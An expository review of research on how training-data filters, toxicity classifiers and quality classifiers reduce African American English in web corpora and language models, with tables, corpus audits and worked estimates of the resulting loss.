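A model trained on less swearing will be worse at predicting swearing. The strictest filter raised the loss most on the kind of text it removed, by 0.90 on web pages with toxicity scores of 0.5 or more, compared with 0.17 on pages that scored below 0.1. A smaller model with 417 million parameters, trained on all of C4, had losses that were higher by a similar amount on both groups, 0.29 and 0.25 respectively, so general weakness doesn't fully explain the filtered model's uneven losses.

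This matters for dialect because the test tweets were not matched for toxicity. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5, against 15.4% of the white-aligned ones. Suppose that dialect itself had no effect, and that each tweet's loss rose only according to its toxicity score. If every tweet above 0.5 behaved like the most toxic web pages and every other tweet like the least toxic, the average increases would be

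African American English: 0.279 × 0.90 + 0.721 × 0.17 ≈ 0.37

white-aligned English: 0.154 × 0.90 + 0.846 × 0.17 ≈ 0.28

The dialect would appear to lose a third more even though the filter had not affected its grammar. This estimate is rough because tweets differ from web pages, but it suggests that profanity could account for much of the gap Welbl and colleagues found. Speakers may still care about that part of the gap if swear words carry ordinary meanings in their dialect.

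Xu and colleagues controlled for this better by using paired tweets that had the same meaning and that Perspective had scored as nontoxic. Their pairs still differ in spelling as well as grammar. One example has "sum" for "some" and "disrespectin" for "disrespecting", and a small model may process such spellings poorly even when it handles the sentence structure well. Their study therefore compares dialects more cleanly than Welbl's, although Welbl's uses a more realistic filter.

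### How far the results reach

Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards. A much larger corpus could still contain enough dialect to learn from after a filter removed a large share of it. If African American English made up 0.1% of a corpus of ten trillion tokens, a filter that deleted half of that text would still leave five billion tokens. Experiments from 2021 can't show whether that is enough for a modern model.

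Tweets are also an odd test for a model trained on web pages. They are short, full of abbreviations and often about something the reader can't see. A model might predict them badly and still understand a question a speaker of the dialect types into a chatbot. Neither study tested whether the models could answer questions or follow instructions in African American English.

Perplexity can also hide harm. Welbl and colleagues proved this for a filter that rejects a model's outputs. If the filter accepts any text of n tokens with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token by no more than

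−(1/n) × ln ε

Suppose a model writes 500-token texts in African American English, and a filter lets through only one in a million of them. The loss on those texts rises by at most 13.8 / 500, or about 0.028 per token, which increases perplexity by less than 3% even though the model has practically stopped writing in the dialect. The proof doesn't cover filters on training data, but Welbl and colleagues argue that the same caution applies to them. So although a large rise in perplexity is a good reason to suspect harm, a small rise is only weak evidence of safety.

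### Newer classifiers and language-model judges

Some older classifiers with the same problem are still in use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a free classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in mainstream English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for mainstream English. Ghimire assumed all the tweets were harmless, so real differences in content could explain part of the gap.

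In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that all of them flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much harmless content about Black people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. This finding is about particular words and subjects, and the services might treat dialect grammar differently.

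Developers can now ask a language model to judge a text instead of using a toxicity classifier, and there is some evidence that larger models' judgments change less with dialect. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tested how often models changed their judgment of whether a sentence was hateful after another language model had rewritten it in a different variety of English, using 3,000 sentences and five varieties. For African American English, GPT-3.5-turbo changed its judgment on 20.0% of sentences and GPT-4-turbo on 8.5%.

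But the rates for British English were slightly higher (20.6% and 10.5%), so rewriting a sentence in any variety may cause much of the change. The direction of the change matters more, because harmless sentences were more likely to be classified as "hateful" when rewritten in African American or Jamaican English than in the other varieties. The rewritten text can also be closer to caricature than to real speech, as in "Ah'ma put it back in, fo sho, after dat procedure".

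Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, used rules to change the grammar of English sentences to imitate ten dialects. The accuracy of three small language models differed by only 2 to 4 percentage points, on average, between standard English and the dialects. This suggests that grammar alone has little effect on how such models rate toxicity. However, across all the languages in the study, the models agreed with human ratings only about half the time, so their consistency across dialects does not show that their ratings are accurate.

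The most recent test covers guard models, which are language models that companies train to flag harmful text. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) compared five open systems, including two current guard models, with native speakers in eleven languages on telling harmful messages from harmless ones that looked alike. The systems did worse than the native speakers in 51 of 55 comparisons. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages. The test didn't cover African American English.

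Better models therefore seem to make fewer mistakes of this kind, but none of these newer studies measured false-positive rates on naturally written African American English that speakers of the dialect had checked. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested were still biased against the dialect. A developer who replaces an old classifier with a language model can hope for less bias but would still need to test for it.

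### The end of the Perspective API

Jigsaw is closing Perspective on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers users no direct help in switching to another tool.

The closure will make the 2021 experiments impossible to repeat exactly. They were already hard to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored the prompts from Welbl's toxicity test with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to nontoxic and only 232 changed the other way. A threshold of 0.05 may therefore have removed quite different pages in 2021 than it would have two years later.

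Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections so that researchers can still compare new classifiers with it. They recommend that new projects use classifiers with publicly downloadable weights and clearly marked versions. One popular choice, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's public comment data and, according to its documentation, scores swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent.

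## An audit of African American English in twelve training corpora

Deas and colleagues ran the dialect-alignment classifier on twelve open corpora of mostly English text to find out how much African American English the finished corpora contain, which tests of single filters can't show. They also tested sixteen filters on texts in the dialect and asked its speakers to judge a sample of what the classifier had found in C4.

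### Shares in the twelve corpora

The researchers counted a document as African American English if that was the most probable of the classifier's four labels. They scanned eight corpora in full. The other four have more than 3 billion documents each, so the researchers scanned a random 250-gigabyte sample of each.

| Corpus | Documents scanned | Labelled African American English | Reported share |
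|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 176 million | 684,099 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 2,684 | 0.03% |
| Dolmino-mix | 165 million | 53,937 | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 38 million | 10,470 | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 238 million | 317,178 | 0.02% |
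| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 105 million | 11,673 | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% |

The researchers report that 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in the corpora are labeled as African American English. They exclude FineWeb-Edu from this range and treat it as a baseline because its developers kept only educational pages. About one in 113,000 of its pages has the label.

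Some of these figures look unreliable. The counts for RedPajama-v2 and Olmo-mix give shares of 0.39% and 0.13%, not the reported 0.18% and 0.02%. RedPajama's total is also hard to explain, because its developers used C4 as a source, and C4 alone has more than four times as many labelled pages. The ranking is therefore doubtful, but every share is below half a percent on either calculation.

Deas and colleagues call African American English underrepresented relative to the African American share of the US population, which is more than a tenth. That is a demanding standard, since many African Americans don't speak the dialect and those who do often write in mainstream English. Nobody knows what share of online writing is in the dialect.

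The share of documents with the label is less than half as large in FineWeb as in C4, but the full FineWeb corpus has 48.6 billion documents. If the sample is typical, about 13 million of them have the label, nearly 50 times as many as in C4. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which sorts FineWeb's documents by region, shows how a sample can make text seem scarce. The sample contained 1.4 million English documents linked to the Caribbean, and the full release contained 66.5 million. Most regions that seemed to lack English text in the sample had plenty in the full release.

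### How much of the shortage the word list explains

C4 is the only corpus in the audit that researchers can compare with and without a particular filter. The classifier labelled 447,032 pages as African American English before the word-list filter and 280,604 after it. The filter removed 37% of these pages, compared with about 7% of all pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports 42% for the same classifier and the same two versions of C4, and the cause of the difference is unclear.

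If the list had removed only 7% of the labelled pages, C4 would have about 134,000 more of them, but their share would still be only 0.11%, up from just under 0.08%.

Earlier cleaning rules removed about 25 times as many pages as the word list did, and some of those rules, such as the one on end punctuation, could easily affect dialect text. The version of C4 from before these rules is public, but neither team reports how much African American English it contains.

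RedPajama-v2 is a rough substitute. Its developers released it as a pool of lightly filtered web pages for others to filter, and it has the highest share of African American English in the audit. If C4's pages started out with a similar share, the earlier rules may have reduced it by a third, or by as much as 70% if RedPajama-v2's document count is right. But even in RedPajama-v2, more than 99.6% of pages lack the label, so the dialect was already scarce in the crawled pages before most of the filtering.

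Quality classifiers may have a much larger effect than the word list. FineWeb-Edu contains the FineWeb pages that passed a test of educational value, and its share of labelled pages is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. For a group this rare, the share after a filter divided by the share before it approximates the retention ratio, so the ratio is about 0.03 for the educational filter, compared with 0.68 for C4's word list on the same team's counts. DCLM-Baseline, which adds a quality classifier to rules much like RefinedWeb's, has about a tenth of RefinedWeb's share.

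The ratios are rough because they compare finished corpora and the FineWeb figure comes from a small sample. They also depend on whether the labelled pages really contain dialect. A quality classifier that removes a page of search terms is working correctly, even if the page was labelled as dialect.

### Sixteen filters

For the filter experiment, Deas and colleagues took equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 pages that the classifier had labeled African American English and White-aligned English, each with a probability of at least 0.8. They scored both groups with an English detector, a toxicity classifier, a perplexity model trained on Wikipedia, and quality classifiers, including those for DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Other filters used a language model to rate each page. The filters for The Pile and for Google's PaLM model were reconstructed from published descriptions.

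Filters give scores on different scales, so the researchers standardised them:

z = (score − average score) / standard deviation

A page with a z of 1 is one standard deviation above that filter's average. The researchers reversed the sign for perplexity so that a higher z always meant a page was more likely to stay.

Thirteen of the sixteen filters gave the African American English pages a lower average score. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers trained to recognise Wikipedia-like text, one from RedPajama and one tested by the DCLM team.

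This is surprising because Wikipedia contains very little dialect. Using Wikipedia as the example of good text doesn't reliably produce this result, since at least two of the three other filters that learned from it favoured mainstream English. One possible explanation is that many of the labelled pages list musicians and songs, as Wikipedia's music articles do.

A lower average score does not tell a developer how many pages a filter would remove. Suppose that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the averages are 0.1 for mainstream pages and −0.1 for dialect pages. The effect of that gap depends on the cutoff:

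| Cutoff | Mainstream pages kept | Dialect pages kept | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (z above −1.28) | 91.6% | 88.1% | 0.96 |
| Strict (z above 1.28) | 11.9% | 8.4% | 0.70 |

How much dialect a filter removes also depends on how the scores are distributed. An average can fall because every dialect page scores slightly lower or because a few score extremely low, and a lenient cutoff would mostly remove pages in the second case. Statistical significance doesn't help much here, because with 235,490 pages, a gap of about a hundredth of a standard deviation would count as significant. Some of the thirteen filters might therefore remove a great deal of dialect and others almost none.

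The African American English pages were also about two-thirds as long as the mainstream ones, and some filters may score short pages differently from long ones.

The researchers then compared three kinds of African American English text: interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), hip hop lyrics, and tweets. Eleven of the sixteen filters gave the interviews the highest scores, and twelve scored tweets above lyrics. The interview transcripts contain the dialect's grammar but probably less of the slang and respelling found in the other two. This suggests that filters penalise unusual words and spellings more than grammar.

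However, the audit did not include interviews, lyrics or tweets in mainstream English for comparison, so a filter might rank the three genres in the same order in any variety of English. Length could also affect the ranking, since the average lyric was 22 times as long as the average tweet. Even when filters score interviews highly, interviews add little text to the corpus because so few transcripts are online.

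### Lyrics, spam and imitation

Much of the text the classifier found in C4 is unlike everyday speech, and some of it is song lyrics. Before word-list filtering, nearly 15% of the labelled pages shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Among the labelled pages that remained afterward, about 12% did.

The researchers consider these figures minimums, because a changed spelling can hide a match. The figures could also be too high, because eight tokens may be only six or seven words and a single match was enough to count the whole page. Some matches could be everyday phrases, and the researchers don't say how many mainstream pages would match by the same test.

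Lyrics do not represent well how people talk to a chatbot. They are performances, with rhymes and exaggerated personas, and the training text contains no reliable sign that they are songs.

The researchers also tried to identify the kinds of websites the pages came from. Only 5% came from sites on a list of about 99,000 popular ones. Most of those were entertainment sites, and many others were technology sites, a category that includes social media and forums.

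Three native speakers judged whether texts seemed to be written by speakers of the dialect. Of the C4 texts in which they saw features of African American English, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and that 70% of those were not written by a person. By these figures, about 49% of the texts with dialect features seemed to come from speakers, 36% from software and 15% from people imitating the dialect.

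C4's pages date from April 2019 or earlier, so its machine-generated text was presumably spam and keyword-filled advertisements rather than chatbot answers. One example text the researchers show annotators is a sales pitch for an instrumental track, full of phrases such as "trap beat" and "hip hop". Human imitators of the dialect included companies trying to sound casual, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below", and forum users who exaggerated it.

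Speakers can be wrong about who wrote a text. Annotators judged 21% of the texts in an earlier collection to be unnatural or probably not by a human, although people were known to have written them in the dialect. Some of C4's doubtful texts are therefore probably genuine, but their 51% share is well above that error rate.

### Judgments of offensiveness

The speakers also rated whether it would ever be appropriate for a language model to produce each text, and whether the text reinforced stereotypes of the dialect or its speakers. They judged 28.9% of the dialect texts in C4 inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping. Both figures were higher for the version without the word list, so the list did remove some of what it was meant to. Many of the texts that got past it disguised swear words with asterisks or altered spellings.

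The speakers rarely agreed on which texts these were. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.188 for appropriateness and −0.021 for stereotyping. If two people each labeled a random quarter of the texts as stereotyping, they would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of texts on average. With a kappa of −0.021, they would agree on 61.7%, slightly less than chance. These estimates are imprecise because each pair of speakers had only about 14 texts in common for these questions.

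The researchers expected disagreement and left the two terms loosely defined to get the speakers' own views. The results are therefore averages of three people's standards, and a fourth person could change them considerably. The evidence supports no stronger claim than the one in the abstract, where Deas and colleagues write that such texts "may be perceived as inappropriate".

The disagreement also makes it harder to build a better filter, because the resulting corpus would depend on which of these speakers a developer asked to choose the texts to remove.

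### Checking the classifier against speakers

All the shares in the audit depend on a classifier built from tweets. The speakers' judgments of C4 texts give the best available test of whether it works on web pages. Deas and colleagues grouped the documents by the probability that the classifier gave to African American English:

| Probability | C4 documents | Speakers saw features of the dialect |
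|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

Weighting each percentage by the number of documents gives

25,328 / 60,204 ≈ 42%

so the label was wrong more often than right. The estimate is rough. About 70% of the documents are in the lowest band, but only about 105 of the judged texts came from it. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 49%.

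Accuracy also falls as the classifier becomes more confident. On tweets, by contrast, Blodgett and colleagues found that habitual "be" and two other constructions became more common as the classifier's probability rose, peaked between 0.7 and 0.8, and then declined slightly, perhaps because the highest-scoring tweets were shorter.

Many of the mislabelled web pages were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The classifier scores words individually, and an ordinary page has many common words that shift its score towards mainstream English. A list has few of them, so a handful of words associated with Black neighbourhoods can give it a very high score. Researchers often require a probability of 0.8 as a precaution, but on web pages this appears to select worse examples.

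If 42% of C4's 280,604 labelled pages contain African American English, the true number is about 118,000, or one page in 3,100. But the speakers judged only documents with a probability of at least 0.5, which are at most about a fifth of the labelled pages. The rest got the label because African American English was the most likely of four options, though its probability was below 0.5. Nobody has checked how many of those pages contain the dialect.

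The classifier must also miss some pages. It labelled 97.8% of C4, or about 357 million pages, as White-aligned English. If one in a thousand of these has a passage in African American English, that is 357,000 pages, more than the classifier found in the whole corpus. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 0.07%.

The evidence for the word list's effect is stronger. In the speakers' sample, the pages the list had removed contained dialect more often than the pages it had kept. If that is true of the labelled pages in general, the list removed real dialect at a higher rate than mislabelled pages, and the 37% figure is too low. However, the speakers were looking for typical "features or terms", so a listed slur may itself have made a text seem like dialect.

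Separately, CGEdit, the detector of grammatical constructions, found every construction less often after filtering with the word list. Omission of the copula, as in "he running", was the most common construction in the unfiltered text but much less prominent in the filtered text. The list contains no grammar rules, so this presumably happened because people who drop the copula in writing also use more of the listed words.

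The sixteen-filter experiment is the most vulnerable to labelling errors, because it used only pages that the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8 of being African American English. In C4, speakers found the dialect in only 30% of such pages. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the pages in the experiment did not contain the dialect, and many of the filters may have scored them lower because they were spam. The experiment shows how filters treat pages that the classifier labels as African American English, which is weaker evidence of how they treat the dialect itself.

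### Whether newer models could do the labelling

Language models may provide better labels. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) had a linguist mark five grammatical features in 100 excerpts from CORAAL interviews, then compared detectors by F1 score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91% when it reasoned before answering, while CGEdit scored 73%. Without reasoning, Gemini scored 69%, below CGEdit.

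Even a detector that scores 91% is not accurate enough to search a web corpus on its own. Gemini found 98% of the features, and 85% of its reports were correct. If a feature appears in one excerpt in five, those figures imply a false alarm in about 4% of the excerpts without it. At the same rates, a search of a million random web pages, of which 1,000 contain the feature, would find 980 of them and raise about 43,000 false alarms.

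Speakers would still have to check the results, or researchers would need a much more precise detector. Newer models may provide one, but it would be more practical to first use them to recheck the pages that the 2016 classifier has already labelled, where dialect is much more common.

### American and British English in six corpora

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared two varieties that both have dictionaries, publishers and national newspapers. They collected 1,813 pairs of equivalent words, 1,538 that differ in spelling, such as "color" and "colour", and 275 that differ in vocabulary, such as "elevator" and "lift". For each pair, they calculated

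American share = American count / (American count + British count)

and averaged the results. They also built a tool called DiAlign, which breaks a text into runs of two to five words and checks whether each run is more common in American or British books. It then combines this evidence to classify the whole text. They ran it on 10,000 documents from each corpus.

| Corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary | Documents DiAlign classed as American |
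|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| C4 | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

American English is more common than British English in every corpus, but British forms still account for roughly a quarter to a third of the matched words in C4. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 0.07% for African American English, because they compare only two varieties and the 0.07% is a share of all pages. The difference is still very large, and it fits the view that a variety's presence in the corpora depends mostly on whether people publish in it, since British English is widely used in newspapers, company websites and government pages and African American English rarely is.

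The measurements are also more trustworthy in that a page's subject has little effect on whether its writer chooses "color" or "colour", which mean the same thing. The dialect-alignment classifier, by contrast, can mislabel a page as dialect because the page is about rap.

DiAlign was 93% accurate on 1,500 news passages, but it may be less accurate on web pages, which are more varied. The 2016 classifier also worked better on the kind of text its makers had tested. DiAlign's results are somewhat more credible because the simple word counts agree with them on the direction of the effect.

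Nayeem and Rafiei treat any departure from an even split as a bias towards American English. But the United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so if people in both countries wrote equally often, about 83% of their text would be American. By that standard, C4 has more British English than expected. However, writers in India, Nigeria and Australia also use many British spellings, so the expected British share should be higher, and some of the "British" text isn't from Britain.

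The audit did not compare corpora before and after filtering, so it can't show whether filters favour American English. C4 and RefinedWeb contain similar shares of American English despite their different cleaning rules, which does not suggest a large effect.

Researchers could use matched pairs to study some features of African American English, for example by comparing how often "talmbout" and "talking about" appear. Grammatical features such as habitual "be" would be harder to study this way, because "be" is one of the most common words in English and only the rest of the sentence shows which meaning the writer intended.

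## Training the same model with and without filters

To find out what a model learns from dialect pages, researchers have to train the same model on differently filtered versions of the same text and compare the results, because counting the pages in a corpus can't show this. Three sets of such runs, from 2023, 2025 and 2026, tested general ability or toxicity rather than dialect, but they help narrow down how a filter could affect a model's African American English.

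### Toxicity filters at five thresholds

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and The Pile. Their C4 still contained the pages that Google's word list removes, so they could test the list as one filter among several. For most of the toxicity runs, they removed pages that the Perspective API scored above a threshold. In one run, they instead removed the pages that seemed least toxic.

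They measured toxic output as Welbl and colleagues did, by how often at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic on Perspective. They then fine-tuned the models on labelled examples and tested how well the models detected offensive statements and answered questions. The last two columns show the percentage change from the model trained on all of C4.

| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxic prompts | Nontoxic prompts | Detecting toxicity | Answering questions |
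|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 84.3% | 41.9% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
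| C4's word list | 79% | 74.7% | 31.8% | −1.8% | – |

Stricter filters made the models less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions. Most of the loss in detection at the strictest threshold came from DynaHate, a dataset written to fool classifiers. Scores on ToxiGen, which covers subtle statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

The word list removed more text than Perspective's 0.7 threshold did. Compared with the model trained on Perspective-filtered text, the word-list model was slightly more toxic after toxic prompts and slightly less toxic after nontoxic ones. Perspective therefore seems to achieve a similar result while removing less text, although it had an advantage because it also scored the models' output.

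Longpre and colleagues tested the model trained with the word list and the model trained on all of C4, but their tests did not include any dialect. Scoring both models on African American English would have come close to showing how the list affects performance on that dialect.

Their results show roughly how filtering less affects toxicity. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 restores about a fifth of the corpus, presumably including many harmless dialect pages that Perspective misjudges, but it also raises the share of toxic outputs after nontoxic prompts from 30% to 40%. That increase is a real drawback if people will use the model without further training, but a smaller one if the developer plans to detoxify it later.

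### Quality filters and what they cost

To filter for quality, Longpre and colleagues used the classifier Google used for PaLM, which scores pages higher if they resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Models trained on the filtered text did better on most kinds of question, even though they had less training text.

| Questions about | Toxicity filter, 61% kept | Quality filter, 91% kept | Quality filter, 46% kept |
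|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | −3.8% | +1.2% | −1.2% |
| Web text | −4.4% | +0.7% | +0.8% |
| Books | −1.4% | −2.2% | −6.7% |
| Biomedicine | −2.5% | +6.1% | +1.7% |
| Academic subjects | −0.3% | +6.4% | +0.8% |
| Common sense | −1.3% | +4.7% | +2.0% |
| Passages altered to be harder | −3.5% | +6.1% | +4.2% |
| Average | −2.7% | +2.5% | +0.7% |

The lightest filter helped most, but questions about books got worse at every level of strictness, the only category to do so. Longpre and colleagues found this perplexing because the classifier's examples of good text include books. The category contains only one dataset, so the result may be a fluke. If it isn't, it is a bad sign for dialect, which appears far more in stories and dialogue than in biomedical writing. A model's average score across many kinds of question can rise while the model gets worse at the kind that matters to a particular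 group.

Quality filtering also made the models more toxic, by 7% to 11% on a combined score. One likely reason is that the classifier scores books highly and books contain a lot of swearing and sex.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because the researchers trained only one model for each filter. They also report the unfiltered C4 model's scores twice, and on one detection test the two figures are 91.2 and 93.1, a difference as large as most of the effects on detection. The drop in toxic output is much too large to be explained by this kind of variation.

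### Does removing a group's text hurt that group?

Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from The Pile, one at a time. This is a closer test of the claim about dialect, because it shows whether a model gets worse at a subject when it is trained without the text on that subject.

Removing a source from the training data sometimes makes a model worse at that source's subject. Without biomedical papers, the model did 5.8% worse on biomedical questions. But without the main academic sources, it did 2.2% better on academic questions, while removing Common Crawl lowered its academic score by 5.9%. The researchers suggest that books and web pages cover enough academic material to make up for the missing papers.

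The same reasoning suggests that filtering out dialect pages would harm a model's factual knowledge less than its understanding of the dialect's forms. A model can learn how to smoke a brisket from mainstream pages, but few of them would teach it that "he be smoking brisket" describes a habit. A test that measures only factual knowledge could therefore miss the damage.

Later training might not repair a gap of this kind. The researchers trained models on web text collected up to different years, then trained them further on examples for each task. Each year of mismatch between the web text and the test still lowered performance by about 0.4 points on average, even when the later examples came from the same period as the test. Dialect might behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that further training can undo the effects of filtering.

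### Adding toxic text on purpose

A toxicity filter makes most sense if a model trained on less abusive text produces less of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this still holds after detoxification. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board, an anonymous forum full of hate speech. They varied the forum's share of the training text from 0% to 25% in steps of five points and trained each version twice.

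They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The most effective was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic text from harmless text, then shifts the activity away from the toxic end as the model writes. The table shows the toxicity of the models' responses to ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means worse predictions.

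| Later treatment | C4 only: toxicity | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

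Before treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after every treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and it rose again at larger shares. General ability hardly changed, and the average over eight benchmarks was 0.51 or 0.52 at every share.

The 4chan model's advantage depends on the prompts. The 4chan model with medium steering and the C4 model with strong steering had about the same loss (2.85 and 2.88), so comparing them is fair. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model was far less toxic, scoring 8.2 against the C4 model's 19.8. On RealToxicityPrompts, a more general set of opening passages, it had no advantage, scoring 14.3 against 13.3.

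Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores rare things. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some features share directions. They measure a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1. An entanglement of 0 means changing feature i does not affect any other feature. In a tiny artificial model with 12 features and four dimensions, features with little training data had higher entanglement, which fell towards the average of about 0.8 as their data increased. So if toxicity is rare in the training text, pushing a model away from toxicity may also push it away from other things.

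Dialect could be one of those things. Li and colleagues did not study it, but African American English is rare in C4, and many of its words appear there alongside swearing. They listed the 50 vocabulary entries closest to each model's toxicity direction. The list for the model trained only on C4 includes "rapper" and "Gay". The list for the model also trained on 4chan includes neither, but it does include "Jew" and "Jews". Fifty words are limited evidence, but neither list suggests that the model cleanly separates toxicity from other concepts.

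These experiments weaken the safety argument for strict filters in pretraining. A developer who can detoxify a model later has less reason to delete every page that a classifier flags, including harmless dialect. But a model won't learn African American English from 4chan posts, and Xu and colleagues found that detoxifying a finished model damaged its African American English more than its mainstream English. Li and colleagues measured steering's side effects only on general web text, so their loss figures would not reveal such damage.

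### When no filter beats every filter

Mohri and colleagues asked whether developers need filters at all if they have enough compute for training. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and filtered them in five ways. Two were the RefinedWeb recipe and the stricter DCLM-Baseline recipe. The other three were single filters: the English check, a repetition filter, which left 45.3% of the text, and a rule requiring common English words, which left 50.4%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as many times as it helped.

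With little computing power, training on unfiltered text produced the worst model. With enough training, unfiltered text produced the best model at sizes of 330 million parameters or more, outperforming text from all five filters. At 15 million parameters, it still did not produce the best model after 100 billion tokens of training.

Adding junk text on purpose did surprisingly little harm. In one test the researchers added pages of made-up words, each three to eight random letters long. In another they added real web pages with the words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample. The smallest model got worse in both tests. The 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except at the largest amount, where it was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris" and "France", so a large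 enough model can learn something from it.

A simple mathematical model shows why size matters. It treats learning as a set of separate tasks and gives the learner a limited number of dimensions, r. The lowest error it can reach, beyond unavoidable noise, is

excess error = Σ σⱼ², summed over every j greater than r

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure how much each pattern contributes, from largest to smallest. The learner spends its dimensions on the largest patterns and gives up on the rest.

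Suppose three equally hard and unrelated tasks make up 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the data, so that their σ² values are 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. A learner with two dimensions learns the first two tasks and nothing about the third, yet its average error is only 0.001. With three dimensions it learns all of them. African American English makes up roughly 0.1% of several corpora, so a small model could fail to learn it with almost no effect on its average error. The example overstates the danger, because the dialect is closely related to mainstream English and a model learns much of it from mainstream text.

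### From a removal rate to a loss

Mohri and colleagues also derive a formula for when a filter helps. They imagine a large, fully trained model that predicts the next word by looking at similar passages in its training text and counting how they continue. With p as the share that continue with the right word before filtering, the filter changes the loss on that word by

change in loss = ln[ p + (1 − p) × (k_other / k_right) ]

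Here k_right is the share of passages with the right word that the filter keeps, and k_other is the share of other passages it keeps. The loss doesn't change if the two are equal, and it rises if k_right is lower.

The formula was not written with dialect in mind, but it fits. Suppose a writer of African American English has typed "he", the next word is "running", and a mainstream writer would have put "is" first. C4's word list kept 58% of the pages labelled African American English and 93.8% of those labelled White-aligned. If half of the similar passages were in the dialect, the change is

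ln[ 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.938 / 0.58) ] = ln 1.31 ≈ 0.27

and the probability of "running" falls from 50% to 38%. If earlier sentences have already made the dialect obvious, so that 95% of the similar passages are in it, the probability falls only from 95% to 92%. A filter should therefore do most of its damage at the start of a text, before the model can tell which variety it is reading. The tests with shuffled pages showed a similar pattern. A model trained on them did better over a whole document but lost its advantage on the very first word.

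However small p is, filtering can't raise the loss by more than ln(1 / retention ratio). The word list has a ratio of 0.62, so perplexity on the affected words could rise to at most about 1.6 times its old value. FineWeb-Edu's classifier has a ratio of roughly 0.03 by Deas and colleagues' counts, which puts the maximum at about 33 times the old perplexity.

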